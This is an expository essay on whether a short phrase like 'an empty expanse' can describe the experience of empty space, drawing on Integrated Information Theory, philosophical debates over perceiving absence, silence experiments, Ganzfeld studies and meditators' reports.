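# Describing the experience of empty space in words

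## What is the puzzle about describing empty space?

An empty expanse is an experience of extended space with no objects in it. Someone who looks into a uniformly dark or white field, with no edge, light or shape, has an experience of this kind. If asked what it is like, that person may well answer "an empty expanse". Most listeners would accept this answer as complete, whereas they might feel that a friend's account of a wedding or a migraine must leave out a great deal.

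This exchange raises the questions of how much the experience contains and how such a short phrase conveys it. Both belong to an older problem. People often find their experiences too detailed to describe, yet they talk about them all day and frequently understand one another. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2023) starts from this tension. The usual examples of experiences that are hard to describe are colors, tastes and pains. Empty space looks like an odd addition because it seems easy to describe.

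### Tononi and Boly's argument

Tononi and Boly (2025) argue in *Integrated Information Theory* that this apparent ease is misleading. Giulio Tononi is a psychiatrist and Melanie Boly a neurologist, both at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Integrated Information Theory* is a long overview of the theory of that name (IIT), which identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects that a system, such as part of the brain, has on itself.

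In their overview, Tononi and Boly hold that every experience is immensely rich, even one of pure darkness and silence. Within the dark expanse, a person can pick out any region, small or large, here or there, which they call a spot. Spots overlap, lie inside one another and join to make larger spots, and on their view an experience without all these spots and relations would not feel extended at all. They refer to *The unfathomable richness of seeing* (Haun and Tononi, 2025) for the fuller case. According to *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026), this structure does not come from objects; when someone reads a page, the printed words only make spots that were already there stand out.

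If there is so much in a dark field, why does hardly anyone notice? Tononi and Boly partly blame a belief common among experts, that people see only a handful of objects at a time plus some rough statistics about the rest. They also point to language. An empty expanse, they write, "is easy to describe—just two words suffice". The two words seem to capture the meaning well enough for one person to convey it to another. But they argue that this works only "because we know what an empty expanse feels like" and can assume that other people know it too.

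Tononi and Boly want to block an argument that runs roughly as follows. A few words describe the experience without leaving anything out, so the experience cannot contain much. They accept that the words work, but not that a short description implies a small content. If the listener already knows the experience, the phrase only has to call it up, so we can't judge how much the experience contains from the length of the phrase, just as we can't judge the length of a novel from its library call number.

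Two words can also pick out something with little in it, such as a blank notebook. So the remark about two words answers an objection to the claim that the expanse is rich, but does not by itself show that it is. To show that, Tononi and Boly rely on IIT and on introspection about what it takes for space to feel extended.

The *phenomenal content* of an experience is what the experience is like for the person having it, in all its detail. This is different from what the person is looking at. A physicist could specify a uniformly dark field with a single brightness value and a boundary, but the experience of looking at it may not be equally simple. Phenomenal content is also different from what the person says or notices, although how much the two can differ is disputed.

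*Richness* is how much an experience contains, but the word means little without a stated measure. Tononi and Boly count parts and relations. Ji and colleagues equate richness with the amount of information in a conscious state. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) ties it to the complexity of the brain's model of reality, meaning how many effective parameters the brain recruits and how much weight they carry. By that last measure, "minimal phenomenal experiences", states of awareness with almost nothing in them, are at the lowest end of richness. Yet Tononi and Boly discuss a closely related group of states, in which long-term meditators report a vast, often luminous extendedness without thoughts or objects, and by their count these should be enormously rich. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything such a meditator experiences and still reach opposite conclusions about how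 rich it was.

### Two claims that can come apart

Tononi and Boly's few sentences contain two claims, and it helps to give them names.

- **The richness claim:** the experience of an empty expanse contains far more than the words "an empty expanse" state.
- **The acquaintance claim:** the words succeed because speaker and listener have both already had such an experience.

*Acquaintance* means knowing something by having experienced it, as opposed to knowing it by description. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) gives the example of a scientist who has never tasted an apple. The scientist could follow every physical change in someone biting into one and still not know the taste. Learning the taste would require eating some apple, and more measurements could not replace that.

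The acquaintance claim could be true even if the richness claim were false. Suppose the feeling of an expanse were one plain quality with no inner parts. The words might still mean little to a person who had never had the feeling. Color is a helpful example. Tononi and Boly say that the hue of a patch seems impenetrable to introspection, "a nut that cannot be cracked", though they suspect that it has a hidden structure. Even someone who thinks that blue is perfectly simple can hold that the word "blue" conveys the experience only to people who have seen blue. If anything, simplicity would make acquaintance more important, since a speaker would have no parts to list.

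Conversely, the richness claim could be true even if the success of the words did not depend on either person having met an empty expanse before. Imagine a chessboard that goes on forever. It has infinitely many squares, each spatially related to every other. Yet a person who has never seen a chessboard can grasp the pattern from a short phrase such as "black and white squares alternating in every row and column", as long as they know what squares, black and white are. Perhaps an empty expanse is similar. It may have a vast number of parts but be so regular that a listener can imagine it using familiar notions like "wide" and "nothing in it".

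The words may also not really convey the experience. Two people might each have a rich experience of space that feels different from the other's, yet agree with the same phrase and never discover the difference. Tononi and Boly allow for a mild version of this. No two brains have exactly the same wiring, so on their theory one person can never perfectly convey to another what they mean by an experience.

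The claims are independent, so evidence for one may not support the other. Even if we knew exactly how many spots a visual field contains, we would still not know how a listener comes to understand the phrase. Showing that only people who have seen a dark field understand the phrase would not establish whether the field contains a billion parts or none.

The richness of an expanse does not show that it is *ineffable*, meaning that words cannot fully express it. Ji and colleagues treat ineffability as a matter of degree, the amount of information lost between the experience and the report, and they see nothing magical in it. *Now is the time*, a review of methods for studying experience between people, applies the same idea to conversation, where differences between the two minds add further losses. The richness claim above is only that a two-word phrase omits most of the content, which does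 not show that two thousand words would omit it too. As Ji and colleagues point out, a picture worth a thousand words is not ineffable for that reason, since one can say a thousand words. Whether a longer description of an expanse could state everything in it is a further question.

### Identifying, evoking and specifying

Tononi and Boly say that two words suffice, or seem to, but whether they do depends on what the description is for. People use descriptions for at least three purposes, and a description can serve one well and be useless for another. It can *identify* an experience by picking it out among those the listener knows, *evoke* one by bringing a similar experience to the listener's mind, or *specify* the experience by stating its content in full.

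The title "Happy Birthday", which also has two words, immediately identifies the tune to someone who knows the song and very likely evokes it, so that the first line starts up in the listener's head. It does not specify the tune, because it does not give the number of notes or whether the second is higher than the first. Someone who has never heard the song may still use the title to ask for a recording, but no melody comes to mind. A written score would do much more for that listener, at least if they read music, because it gives every pitch and duration. Even a score leaves out the singer's voice, so whether it counts as a full specification depends on what one takes the content to be.

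The phrase "an empty expanse" identifies the experience very well, distinguishing it from the experience of a starry sky, a crowded room or a fog with a lamp in it. It also evokes the experience, at least for listeners who know what looking into darkness is like. It seems much weaker as a specification, because it mentions no regions or relations between them. In these terms, Tononi and Boly's diagnosis is that people see that the phrase identifies and evokes the experience, and wrongly conclude that it also specifies it.

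In their account, communication works mainly by evoking experience. The meaning of an experience is the way it feels, or, as *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) puts it, "the feeling is the meaning". A text or an utterance triggers an experience in the listener but does not contain its meaning. Communication takes place when part of the speaker's experience leads, through the message, to a similar structure in the listener. The listener must therefore be conscious and have a brain capable of a similar enough experience. Shared surroundings and learning improve the match. Tononi and Boly say that meaning is incommunicable between two very different brains.

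*Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) holds that no description will convey an experience that has no analogue in the listener's own history. The analogue can be fairly loose. A person with normal sight can easily imagine a shade between cobalt blue and royal blue, even if they have never seen that exact shade. A strong version of the acquaintance claim would therefore require the listener to have experienced empty space, while a weaker one would require only experiences similar enough to build it from.

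A well-known experiment shows how badly people can misjudge what they have conveyed. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a familiar song on a table while a listener tried to name it. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* reports that listeners identified 3 of 120 songs, though the tappers had predicted they would identify half. The tappers heard the melody in their heads as they tapped and assumed the listeners heard it too.

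The songs were familiar, so the listeners probably failed because of the taps rather than ignorance of the music. Communication therefore requires both acquaintance with the right item and a message that leads the listener to it. The phrase "an empty expanse" evidently does this far better than taps on a table. The tappers' overconfidence is the closer parallel to Tononi and Boly's point, because the tappers attributed to the signal something that came from their own knowledge. They discovered their mistake when their listeners failed, but people who talk about an empty expanse are understood, or seem to be, so nobody has a reason to ask how much of the understanding came from the words.

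### Why an empty field is a harder test than a busy scene

Suppose someone describes a railway platform at rush hour as "packed". The speaker also saw faces, coats, a clock and a woman running, and the listener knows there were things of this sort and can ask about them. Everyone agrees that descriptions of such scenes leave things out, and the only dispute is about how much of the rest the speaker experienced.

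*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) states the common view in a general form: even a single word such as "red" compresses a far richer experience. On this view, experience feels ineffable because people still attend to the leftover that their words cannot capture. The leftover is obvious on the platform, but most people would not report one in front of a dark, objectless field. Either nothing is left over there, or something is and people do not notice it.

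Tononi and Boly think people do not notice that space is itself part of their experience. We live in space "like fish in water", they say, and treat it as the background against which colors and objects appear. They find the same oversight in philosophy, where writers on consciousness regularly ask why blue should feel like blue, but hardly any have asked why space should feel extended.

A curious listener could still ask whether the field is black or dark gray, or whether it seems to have an edge, but would soon run out of questions. Tononi and Boly could reply that there are countless more. Is there a region just left of the center? Does it lie within a larger one? Does it overlap the region below it? Nobody asks these because the listener already knows that the answer is yes for every expanse anyone has ever seen. A skeptic would say that the region left of the center was not part of the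 experience until the question drew attention to it, so the two words omitted nothing.

The two sides disagree about whether there is anything substantial in how space itself feels that a description could leave out. The platform example cannot settle this, because both sides can point to the coats and the clock as things the description omits. The dark field has neither, so if the words "an empty expanse" leave out anything substantial, it must be something about how the space itself feels.

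## Is empty space something we see, or only the absence of things?

It is unclear what a description of empty space has to capture. Seeing an empty region may just be seeing that nothing is there, in which case the word "empty" describes nearly all of the experience. Or the region itself may appear to the viewer, with its own look or feel, and "empty" conveys only that it contains no objects.

A chair has a color and edges, while the air between two chairs seems to have neither. According to *Seeing depicted space (or not)* (2018), material objects have a "look" of a kind that empty space apparently lacks. If that is right, it is natural to explain the experience of space in terms of the objects that could be there.

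### A place where something could be

On the absence view, to see a region as empty is to see it as a place where a visible object could be but isn't. Laura Gow, in *Empty Space, Silence, and Absence*, calls this kind of account the majority view in the philosophy of perception and argues against it.

In his 1992 essay "Sight and Touch", the philosopher Michael Martin holds that we see the space in which objects are located as well as the objects, and that we see it as "a potential location for objects of vision". Ian Phillips, in *Hearing and Hallucinating Silence*, retells Martin's example of a Polo, a ring-shaped mint. To see the mint as a ring, a viewer has to see the hole in the middle and the area around the outside. In bodily awareness, by contrast, people who stretch out their arms can feel that their hands are some distance apart without being aware of the space between them.

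Martin uses the visual field to explain the difference between seeing an empty place and not seeing a place at all. Viewers are aware that there is more to see than what they see now. Phillips pictures the field as a cone that widens from the eyes. Viewers don't see the sides of the cone, but they sense the limits beyond which they would have to turn to see more. A place inside those limits can look empty because an object there would be visible, while the place behind a viewer's head doesn't look any way at all.

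On Louise Richardson's 2010 account, a person sees the place between two bookends as empty by seeing it as a place where they would see a visible object if one were there. Richardson also describes looking out to sea from a deserted beach on a cloudless day, in a passage quoted in Clare Mac Cumhaill's *Co-seeing and seeing through* (2020). Even there, it would seem that there was more to see than one could currently see, and Richardson thinks the same would be true in outer space. If so, the sense of a limited view onto a larger space does not depend on having objects in view.

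In *The perception of absence, space and time* (2011), Matthew Soteriou asks, in part, how an absent object could produce an experience when it reflects no light. His explanation relies heavily on features of visual experience that stay roughly constant whatever is in view, above all the awareness of a region as one where objects could be seen. He similarly treats silence as an interval of time that the listener hears as empty of sounds.

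These accounts suit a gap on a well-lit shelf better than a dark field. A book in a pitch-dark room would not be visible, so nobody can see the darkness as a place where a book would show up. A defender could answer that a lit lamp would show up. Phillips quotes a different view from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who held that someone who sees the dark sees a look that is present and signifies the absence of light. On this view, a dark expanse has an appearance even if the gap between the bookends has none.

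### Gow's objection

Gow begins by stating the absence view precisely, as the claim that seeing empty space consists in seeing a region *as* lacking objects. This is stronger than the claim that empty regions lack objects, which is true of every empty region but doesn't show that people who see one experience an absence. The reader's room, for example, presumably lacks Socrates riding a unicorn, but few readers were experiencing that absence a moment ago.

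Seeing empty space and experiencing an absence do not always go together. When Jean-Paul Sartre describes looking for Pierre in a café, he experiences Pierre's absence in a room full of tables, mirrors, smoke and voices, with hardly any empty space in sight. Drivers who find an empty parking space where they left their car do experience an absence. According to Gow, the sight of the tarmac causes a further, intellectual experience with a content like "My car is gone!". Most of the empty space that people see in a day causes no such experience.

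Gow's main argument then concerns the space overhead. If experiencing that space consisted in experiencing the absence of certain objects, people should know at once which objects those were, or at least have some idea. It is not enough to list things that happen not to be there, such as a goldfish or an armchair. Infants and animals could not name the objects, and Gow does not expect them to. But adults have to think hard even to come up with low-hanging lights, so Gow concludes that the experience does not consist in experiencing such absences.

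A defender might reply that people can miss something specific without knowing what it is, as when a word is on the tip of the tongue. Gow answers that when the word comes, they recognize it as the one they were looking for. Nobody who thinks of low-hanging lights recognizes them in that way.

Defenders could also say that we see the space as empty of objects in general. Gow thinks that if we did, examples should still come easily. Gow also doubts that anyone can see that a space is free of objects in general, though a person can *think* it, because perception at least seems to be of particular things, such as this cup or that noise. Also, if every experience of empty space consisted in the absence of objects in general, experiencing the space above the customers in a café would be just like experiencing the space in the sugar bowl.

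This part of the case is weaker. Richardson's conditional refers only to "some visible object", and passengers can see that a train seat is free without having any particular occupant in mind. If the experience is general, we should expect difficulty in naming candidates. The two spaces in the café also differ in size and place, which seems enough to tell them apart. However, this last answer relies on the viewer's awareness of a region with a size, a shape and a location, and none of those is an absence.

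Someone who rejects the absence view could claim that space looks like a positive thing, but does not have to. Gow sketches that option and suspects that it does not fit how the experience seems. We might instead perceive empty space without experiencing it either as something or as an absence, a possibility Gow considers worth pursuing. Or the experience might be a kind of thought rather than a perception.

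### Feeling empty space by moving through it

Mac Cumhaill (2015) argues in *Perceiving Immaterial Paths* that empty space has an appearance when we see it, so seeing it is not best treated as perceiving an absence. The more surprising claim is that people can also feel empty space.

Mac Cumhaill's *The Tactual Ground, Immersion and the "space between"* draws on the psychologist David Katz, who in 1925 described moving a hand over the bristles of a stiff brush. The hand feels many separate points, and between them, Katz wrote, there is empty tactual space rather than nothing. This is puzzling because Katz also held that sensation disappears when resistance does. We feel wind but not still air, and empty space offers even less resistance.

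Mac Cumhaill's answer relies on kinesthesia, the sense of one's own body moving. In one example, Jane and Holden from *The Catcher in the Rye* are in a dark cinema, and Jane reaches out and touches Holden's hand. His hand may feel just as smooth and soft at first contact as it does later, when she is simply holding it, but she feels that she has arrived at the surface of something only at first contact. Mac Cumhaill thinks this difference must come from the empty stretch that Jane's hand crossed, and that to feel a surface as the boundary of a thing, a person has to feel something of what lies outside it.

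The philosopher C. B. Martin says that blind people sweeping a hand ahead of them perceive an absence. Mac Cumhaill replies that this confuses the absence of obstacles with the empty region itself. A shell-shocked soldier who hears nothing may wonder whether everything is silent or the blast has caused deafness. A wounded soldier moving an arm does not wonder in the same way whether the arm is numb or passing through empty space, because the movement produces a sensation. The experience of empty space therefore has a positive cause.

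The feeling of a hand passing through space might still be only a sign from which people infer the space around them. Mac Cumhaill responds with a distinction from Elizabeth Anscombe. The feeling of going down in a lift can also be described as a sudden lightness with the stomach lurching upward. The feeling of a hand passing through space seems to have no other description, so Mac Cumhaill concludes that it is not a separate sensation that merely accompanies the movement. Another objection is that the hand fills the space it is supposed to feel as empty. Mac Cumhaill answers that at any instant the hand fills only part of the region it is crossing.

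A skeptic can grant all of these observations and still insist that a person feels only a moving hand. Mac Cumhaill also assumes, without defending it here, that space is a real thing in its own right. The account may explain how somebody comes to know what empty space is like, but because it requires movement, it can't by itself explain what a person sitting motionless before a dark field experiences.

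### Experiments on silence

Silence is the closest analogue of empty space that psychologists have tested. Philosophers disagree about whether people hear it or merely notice that they are hearing nothing. In *The perception of silence*, Goh, Phillips and Firestone (2023) looked for evidence in illusions of duration. Sounds can distort how long an interval seems, and if silences do the same, the auditory system presumably treats them as events too. They ran seven online experiments, with 100 participants in each of the first six and 400 in the last.

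In a known illusion, one long tone seems longer than two short tones with the same total duration. In the first experiment, participants listened to background noise, such as a busy restaurant or a train, which cut out either once or twice. When the two sequences were equally long, the 85 people left after exclusions judged the single silence to be longer 66% of the time, the same figure as for tones in the original study. In the second experiment, 97 people after exclusions held down a key to reproduce the duration, and the illusion appeared again. In the third, with 86, a bird chirped in the middle of one silence, so the silence seemed to continue behind it. Participants reproduced this silence as longer than two silences separated by an equally loud return of the noise, so distraction could not explain the whole effect.

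Experiments four to six used pairs of tones. Participants were more likely to judge the tones far apart when they came during a break in restaurant noise than when there had been no noise (99 people after exclusions). Two controls, with 95 and 89 people, ruled out that this was due to surprise at the noise stopping or to noise playing while people answered. In the seventh experiment, two sounds, such as an engine and an organ, played at once, and one of them dropped out for two seconds, four times in a row. If the other then dropped out instead, the 368 participants tended to hear that silence as about 66 milliseconds longer than they otherwise would.

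Goh and colleagues conclude that people genuinely hear silence. This is reasonable for silences of this kind, and it counts against the idea that only something with positive sensory qualities can shape perception. But duration judgments do not settle whether people hear silence *as* an absence of sounds, which is all that Gow denies. Gow is neutral about whether people hear silence.

The results apply only partly to empty space. Every silence that produced an illusion had noise before and after it, or another sound playing alongside, so it was more like the hole in a mint than an expanse with nothing around it. Goh and colleagues point out that even the comparison with holes is imperfect, because a viewer sees a hole and its edges together, whereas the noise around a total silence stops during the silence. A similar need for contrast appears in *The sound of silence*, a study of how distractors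 become linked to people's responses. Silence paired with a tone had effects comparable to those of two different tones, but the researchers could not measure an effect of silence alone because they could not present two distinct silences.

Absolute silence would be a better counterpart to the empty expanse. Goh and colleagues leave open whether anyone can perceive it, and it may be physically unattainable given the sounds of breathing and blood flow. In their tone-pair experiments, pure silence was the baseline, the condition they expected not to stretch time. The design is based on a visual illusion in which two dots inside a rectangle look farther apart than two dots in empty space. These methods can therefore detect the perception of a bounded absence, but they use an unbounded one as the baseline. Goh and colleagues also suggest that the brain may represent a silence as an event without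 content, so evidence that people perceive silence is not evidence that the experience is rich.

### Kant on removing everything but space

Immanuel Kant claimed in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that we can think of space without objects but cannot represent the absence of space. If this is true, space is hardly a mere absence of things, since it remains when we take all the things away. Kant also argued that extension and shape remain if we take away from the idea of a body what the understanding contributes, such as force and divisibility, and what belongs to sensation, such as hardness and color.

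Carl Stumpf, a philosopher and psychologist, objected in 1873 that nobody can finish this subtraction, because taking away all the color leaves black, which is a color. Mac Cumhaill replies that Stumpf is right about imagination but not about perception, because we see colorless space whenever we see things through it. Mac Cumhaill draws on Edmund Husserl, who noticed that a table seems to grow as we approach it, while the space around it does not seem to grow in the same way or have a front and a back. Kant's defenders can add that Kant was writing about the form in which we order sensations, not about a mental picture.

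Mac Cumhaill's reply works for the space between a reader and a page. But an empty expanse has no page on the far side, and in that case Stumpf seems to be right that the field is always dark, white or some shade between. Kant argues for a limit on what we can represent, but we cannot infer from it how much a person experiences once the objects are gone. Reports from people who have looked into a completely uniform field of view, or Ganzfeld, are better evidence on that.

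### What "empty" leaves undescribed

On the absence view, to call a space "empty" is to say what is missing from it, and that description can be nearly complete however large the space is. Someone told that a warehouse is empty has no further contents to ask about. The phrase "an empty expanse" omits the color, but one more word would add it.

On the positive view, "empty" means only that there are no objects. It does not describe the extended field itself or any spots a viewer could pick out within it, so only "expanse" describes the field. Tononi and Boly's claim concerns this noun, and the absence view is less of a problem for them than it first appears. Martin, Richardson and Soteriou all explain emptiness in terms of a region the viewer is already aware of, and one can explain why a region looks empty without explaining why it looks extended.

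## What do people report when they experience nothing but space?

People who spend half an hour looking at an empty expanse use far more than two words to describe it, and they often disagree. Most of the evidence comes from the Ganzfeld (German for "whole field"), which psychologists have studied since the 1930s.

The easier way to create a uniform visual field, or Ganzfeld, is to cut a ping-pong ball in half, fix the halves over someone's open eyes and shine an even light on them, often while playing steady noise through headphones. *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld* calls this perceptual deprivation, to distinguish it from the sensory deprivation of a blindfold, because light still reaches the eyes but has no structure. A more laborious method seats the observer in front of a large, evenly lit surface. *Time Perception and the Experience of Time* endorses an old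 warning that the two methods very likely produce different fields, so observers may sometimes disagree because they used different equipment.

### From a wall to a mist

The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Metzger published the classic study in 1930. *Licht ohne Schatten* (Schlachter, 2010), a thesis on Ganzfelds in psychology and art, describes the set-up. Metzger's team smoothed a wall in a large hall and painted it with zinc white and chalk. They extended its flat middle, four meters square, with angled canvas screens on every side. The observer sat 1.25 meters from the wall with head tilted back. A projector about six meters from the wall lit the whole field, and the team could vary the brightness.

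In strong light, observers saw a flat wall. In weaker light, the wall turned into an evenly curved hollow that surrounded them, and Metzger compared the moment of change to being inside a balloon as it inflates. As they kept looking, the boundary softened into mist. Eventually the space had no definite width, and its color grew denser with distance. Metzger found it unpleasant and dizzying to watch the boundary dissolve, and noticed that the eyes searched for something firm to fix on.

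The wall explains part of this. At the highest brightness, a sharp-eyed observer could just make out the grain of the paint, and anyone who looked for the joins between the screens could find them. Metzger concluded that people can see a surface only if it has some unevenness, either a texture or an edge. Without any, a person facing a nearby wall should feel, like a person in real fog, that they are floating in a luminous mist that thickens at some indefinite distance.

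The phrase "an empty expanse" describes the wall, the hollow and the mist equally well, so a listener could not tell from the phrase alone which one the speaker was looking at.

Kurt Koffka, another Gestalt psychologist, took the mist as evidence that the most primitive kind of seeing is already three-dimensional. The psychologists Gibson and Waddell tested this in 1952 by fixing translucent half-spheres over people's eyes. In Schlachter's account, their observers described what they saw as fog, cloud, a curtain, a wall, "nothing" or "something", and called it soft, endless, milky, heavy or empty. Gibson and Waddell concluded that a uniform field is neither flat nor deep, because its depth is indeterminate. This is a problem for anyone who expects the word "expanse" to convey how far away things seem, because some of these observers described a curtain and others described something endless.

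### When seeing itself seems to stop

Walter Cohen varied the brightness, wavelength and uniformity of the light in a study published in 1957. Observers described a fog they could not locate, and some felt immersed in it or felt it entering their bodies. A blue field seemed less dense than a red or colorless one. Some then felt as if they had lost their sight. One observer quoted by Schlachter said "I feel blind. I'm not even seeing blackness", and added that this was different from the black when the lights are out.

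The lamp was still on and the field was as uniform as before, so "a bright, empty expanse" still accurately described what was in front of this observer, but it no longer described the experience. The report is also weak evidence against treating the experience of an empty field as the mere absence of things, since the observer could tell an empty field from having no field at all.

Lloyd Avant's 1965 review describes further effects. Observers hurried to find something to fix their eyes on, and those who failed began to see the blood vessels of their own retinas or gradations of light and shade. Observers also became unsure where they were looking. Avant reports another of Cohen's studies, in which about twenty minutes of exposure left people very tired, with a feeling of lightness in the body, poor balance and a disturbed sense of time, and some seemed drunk.

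People who look at a uniform stimulus may not have an empty experience for long. Wackermann, Pütz and Allefeld (2008), in *Ganzfeld-induced hallucinatory experience, its phenomenology and cerebral electrophysiology*, found that most observers have pseudo-hallucinations, images they do not take to be real. A sense of blindness is rarer, and Dorsch (2024), in *Can You See a Ganzfeld?*, puts it at roughly 13% of the time, after about fifteen minutes.

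These figures are relevant to an argument by the philosopher Susanna Schellenberg, who holds that to perceive anything, a person must discriminate some particular thing from its surroundings. A Ganzfeld contains nothing to discriminate, so on this view nobody can see one, and Schellenberg cites the reports of blindness in support. Dorsch asks what people see in the quarter of an hour before they report blindness. One possible answer is that they look at the top left, then at the bottom right, and discriminate the areas they attend to even though nothing in the field differs. On this account, as they lose their sense of distance, they can no longer tell these areas apart, and vision seems to fail.

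This is speculative, and Dorsch eventually rejects Schellenberg's view. But the areas in Dorsch's account closely resemble the spots that Tononi and Boly say anyone can pick out in an expanse. If Dorsch's account is right, the ability to pick them out depends on attention and can decline while the light stays the same.

Researchers have made the disagreement worse by using inconsistent words for the fading. *And then there was light in the Ganzfeld* distinguishes three kinds of fading to reduce the confusion. In the resulting scheme, "fade-out" is a gradual loss of color and brightness, "black-out" is a field turning dark gray or black, and "blank-out" is a loss of color that leaves the field light gray or white. Other researchers have used "blankout" for a complete loss of vision, in which people cannot even tell whether their eyes are open. "Blackout" has also been used in different ways.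 The vision scientist Moshe Gur used it in 1991 for a total lack of visual sensation, which Cohen's observer distinguished from blackness.

### Twenty-five minutes in colored light

The most detailed recent study, *The Multifaceted Ganzfeld at the Crossroad Between Visual Perception and Consciousness* (Pistolas, Quétard and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments. In the first, 28 people sat before a curved translucent screen lit red from behind. In the second, 45 people saw the same screen change color every five minutes. In the third, 67 people viewed *Enter the Light*, an installation by the Dutch artist Jaap van den Elzen. Each session lasted 25 minutes, with white noise, brown noise or no noise. Participants turned a dial one way when they saw something that was not there and the other way when the color faded. The researchers recorded their eye movements and brain waves, and interviewed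 them afterwards for about ten minutes.

Eighty people, about 58% of the sample, described some loss or distortion of depth. They spoke of looking into infinity, an endless room, or a sea of colored light. Some said the wall disappeared, and others said it moved nearer or farther away than normal. During black-outs, one person had no sense of depth, while another felt the wall come closer. In the third experiment, 36% said that blue seemed farther away or more spacious, and 29% said that red seemed closer. This agrees with Cohen's finding that blue was less dense. But Cohen's observers felt less immersed in blue, whereas some of the new participants felt they were diving into it.

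Participants also felt that they were floating, sinking, or sitting inside the image, and some connected their dizziness with the endless space. A purely visual description would omit these feelings.

In Pistolas and colleagues' experiments, the rate of depth reports rose from 15% in the first to 63% in the second and 76% in the third. Changing colors may have given participants something to compare, and the third group was older and had come to see an artwork. Some participants also had trouble understanding what the interviewer meant by depth, and the interviewer dropped the question if an explanation didn't help. Participants who didn't report depth may therefore not have experienced it, or may have been confused by the question. For these reasons, the results don't show that people in front of the steady red screen had a more ordinary experience of depth.

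These interviews neither support nor refute Tononi and Boly's claim that the experience of empty space is rich, with countless overlapping regions. People said more than "an empty expanse", but they described density, distance, temperature and mood, or made comparisons to the sea. None of the published examples mentions overlapping regions, though nobody was asked about them.

### Do the experiences differ, or only the words?

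When one observer says "curtain" and another says "endless", they may be having different experiences or describing the same one differently. Physiological measurements provide some evidence about which is true. In all three of Pistolas and colleagues' experiments, participants' eyes moved less during fading and in the two seconds before they reported it. Alpha activity, a brain rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, rose before reports of fading and fell before reports of hallucinations. In *Electrophysiological and phenomenological effects of short-term immersion in an altered sensory environment*, a study of 22 people, those with a faster alpha rhythm pressed a button to report fading more often. There is no obvious reason why word choice would follow brain rhythms in this way, so at least some of the differences in fading are probably real. However, we cannot use these measures to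 determine whether a fog looks near or far.

The dark field is a harder case because reports of it disagree. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *When Your Eyes Are Closed, What Do You See?* traces two centuries of reports by scientists who sat in the dark and described what they saw. In 1819 the physiologist Johann Purkinje described cloudy bands that drifted to the center of the field in about eight seconds. Johannes Müller saw circular waves that moved outward, and Hermann von Helmholtz saw two sets of waves. By the end of the century, scientists had almost stopped reporting such bands and waves. Gustav Fechner reported black with a fine dust of light, Ewald Hering a neutral gray, and George Ladd the most brilliant colors he had ever seen.

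These men may have had different experiences, but Schwitzgebel finds it odd that Fechner's acquaintances all happened to see black and Hering's all gray. Most of the scientists also presented their own experience as typical. Hering's theory of color vision predicted that an unstimulated eye would settle at gray. Expectation could have shaped what these men experienced or only what they wrote down. It cannot be the whole explanation, since some observers were surprised by what they found. Francis Galton would have sworn that his dark field was nearly uniform black until he practiced examining it and found continually changing patterns.

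Reports about space itself also vary. Erich Jaensch wrote in 1923 that most of his subjects described the gray of the dark field as a surface, but others as a space. Most of the people Schwitzgebel interviewed denied that the field looked any particular distance away. Schwitzgebel himself was tempted to place it about two inches in front of his "subjective center", though he had previously had no opinion about where that center was.

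One of his own tests is easy to repeat. With his eyes closed in a lit office, he judged the field to be mainly black. He then put his palms over his eyes, and the field became black by comparison. When he removed them, it looked gray and seemed to have been gray all along. Either the first judgment was wrong or he had lost track of the experience within seconds, even though a single color filling the whole field ought to be about the easiest thing to report about an empty expanse.

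### Infinite space and pure awareness

Meditators seem better placed to describe such states than a volunteer with ping-pong balls on the eyes, because many have spent years observing them. Early Buddhist texts describe a series of absorptions, states of deep and steady concentration. In one, the meditator stops perceiving any material form and attends to the thought that space is infinite. In the next, the meditator attends to infinite consciousness, and in the one after that, to nothingness.

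In the absorption of infinite space, the meditator is aware of space but not of objects, so it is a good candidate for an experience of an empty expanse. In later absorptions, the meditator has gone beyond the perception of infinite space. The tradition therefore treats an experience of space and an experience with neither objects nor space as different attainments, although modern writers often group both under headings such as "contentless" or "pure" awareness. The texts are also instructions for practice, so a meditator who has learned to expect infinite space may describe the result in the words of the instructions.

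Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger surveyed meditators about experiences of "pure awareness" in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Questionnaire* (2021). The meditators rated 92 items about such an experience online, in five languages. Of 3,627 submitted responses, 1,403 were usable. Gamma and Metzinger looked for groups of items that people tended to rate alike and settled on twelve, called factors, which together explained 44% of the variation in the answers. One factor was "Sensory Perception in Body and Space". "Wakeful Presence", "Luminosity" and "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness" were separate factors.

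In these ratings, space was associated more closely with the body than with wakefulness or emptiness, which is another reason to distinguish awareness of space from awareness without objects. The survey doesn't show how space felt to anyone, because participants rated sentences that somebody else had written. A meditator who experienced a vast dark field and another who merely felt unconfined could both have given spaciousness a high rating. Participants were also self-selected and relied on memory, almost two thirds answered in German, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

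Some people report something similar in sleep. *Nothingness Is All There Is* is an interview study of people who remember being aware while asleep, but not of any ordinary object. Several described a "nothingness phase" without visual imagery. One participant called it blackness, another said it was darker than a dark room, and a third called it white, explaining that nothing was there, not even black. Others said they were in a light, or were the light themselves.

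The person who said "white" apparently meant the absence of blackness, not a bright field. If an interviewer had stopped at "white and empty", a listener would have imagined a snowfield, and neither person would have noticed the misunderstanding.

### Can a better interview produce a better description?

Two methods aim to help ordinary people describe experience more accurately. In psychologist Russell Hurlburt's Descriptive Experience Sampling, a participant carries a beeper that sounds at random moments through the day. The participant jots down whatever they were experiencing in the last undisturbed moment before each beep, then goes through the handful of samples with an interviewer within about a day. The interviewer asks what the participant was experiencing at each of those moments and tries not to suggest an answer. They repeat this over several days, because people usually need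 practice before they stop reporting theories about themselves.

A micro-phenomenological interview covers one past experience, chosen by the participant, at much greater length. The interviewer helps them relive it by asking where they were and what they could see and hear. Then they go through the experience in order and return to each phase for finer detail. The interviewer asks how something appeared and avoids asking why. When the participant offers a judgment ("it was peaceful"), the interviewer asks how they knew. *Now is the time* notes that such interviews yield rich but idiosyncratic descriptions, which are harder to match with physiological recordings than simple ratings are.

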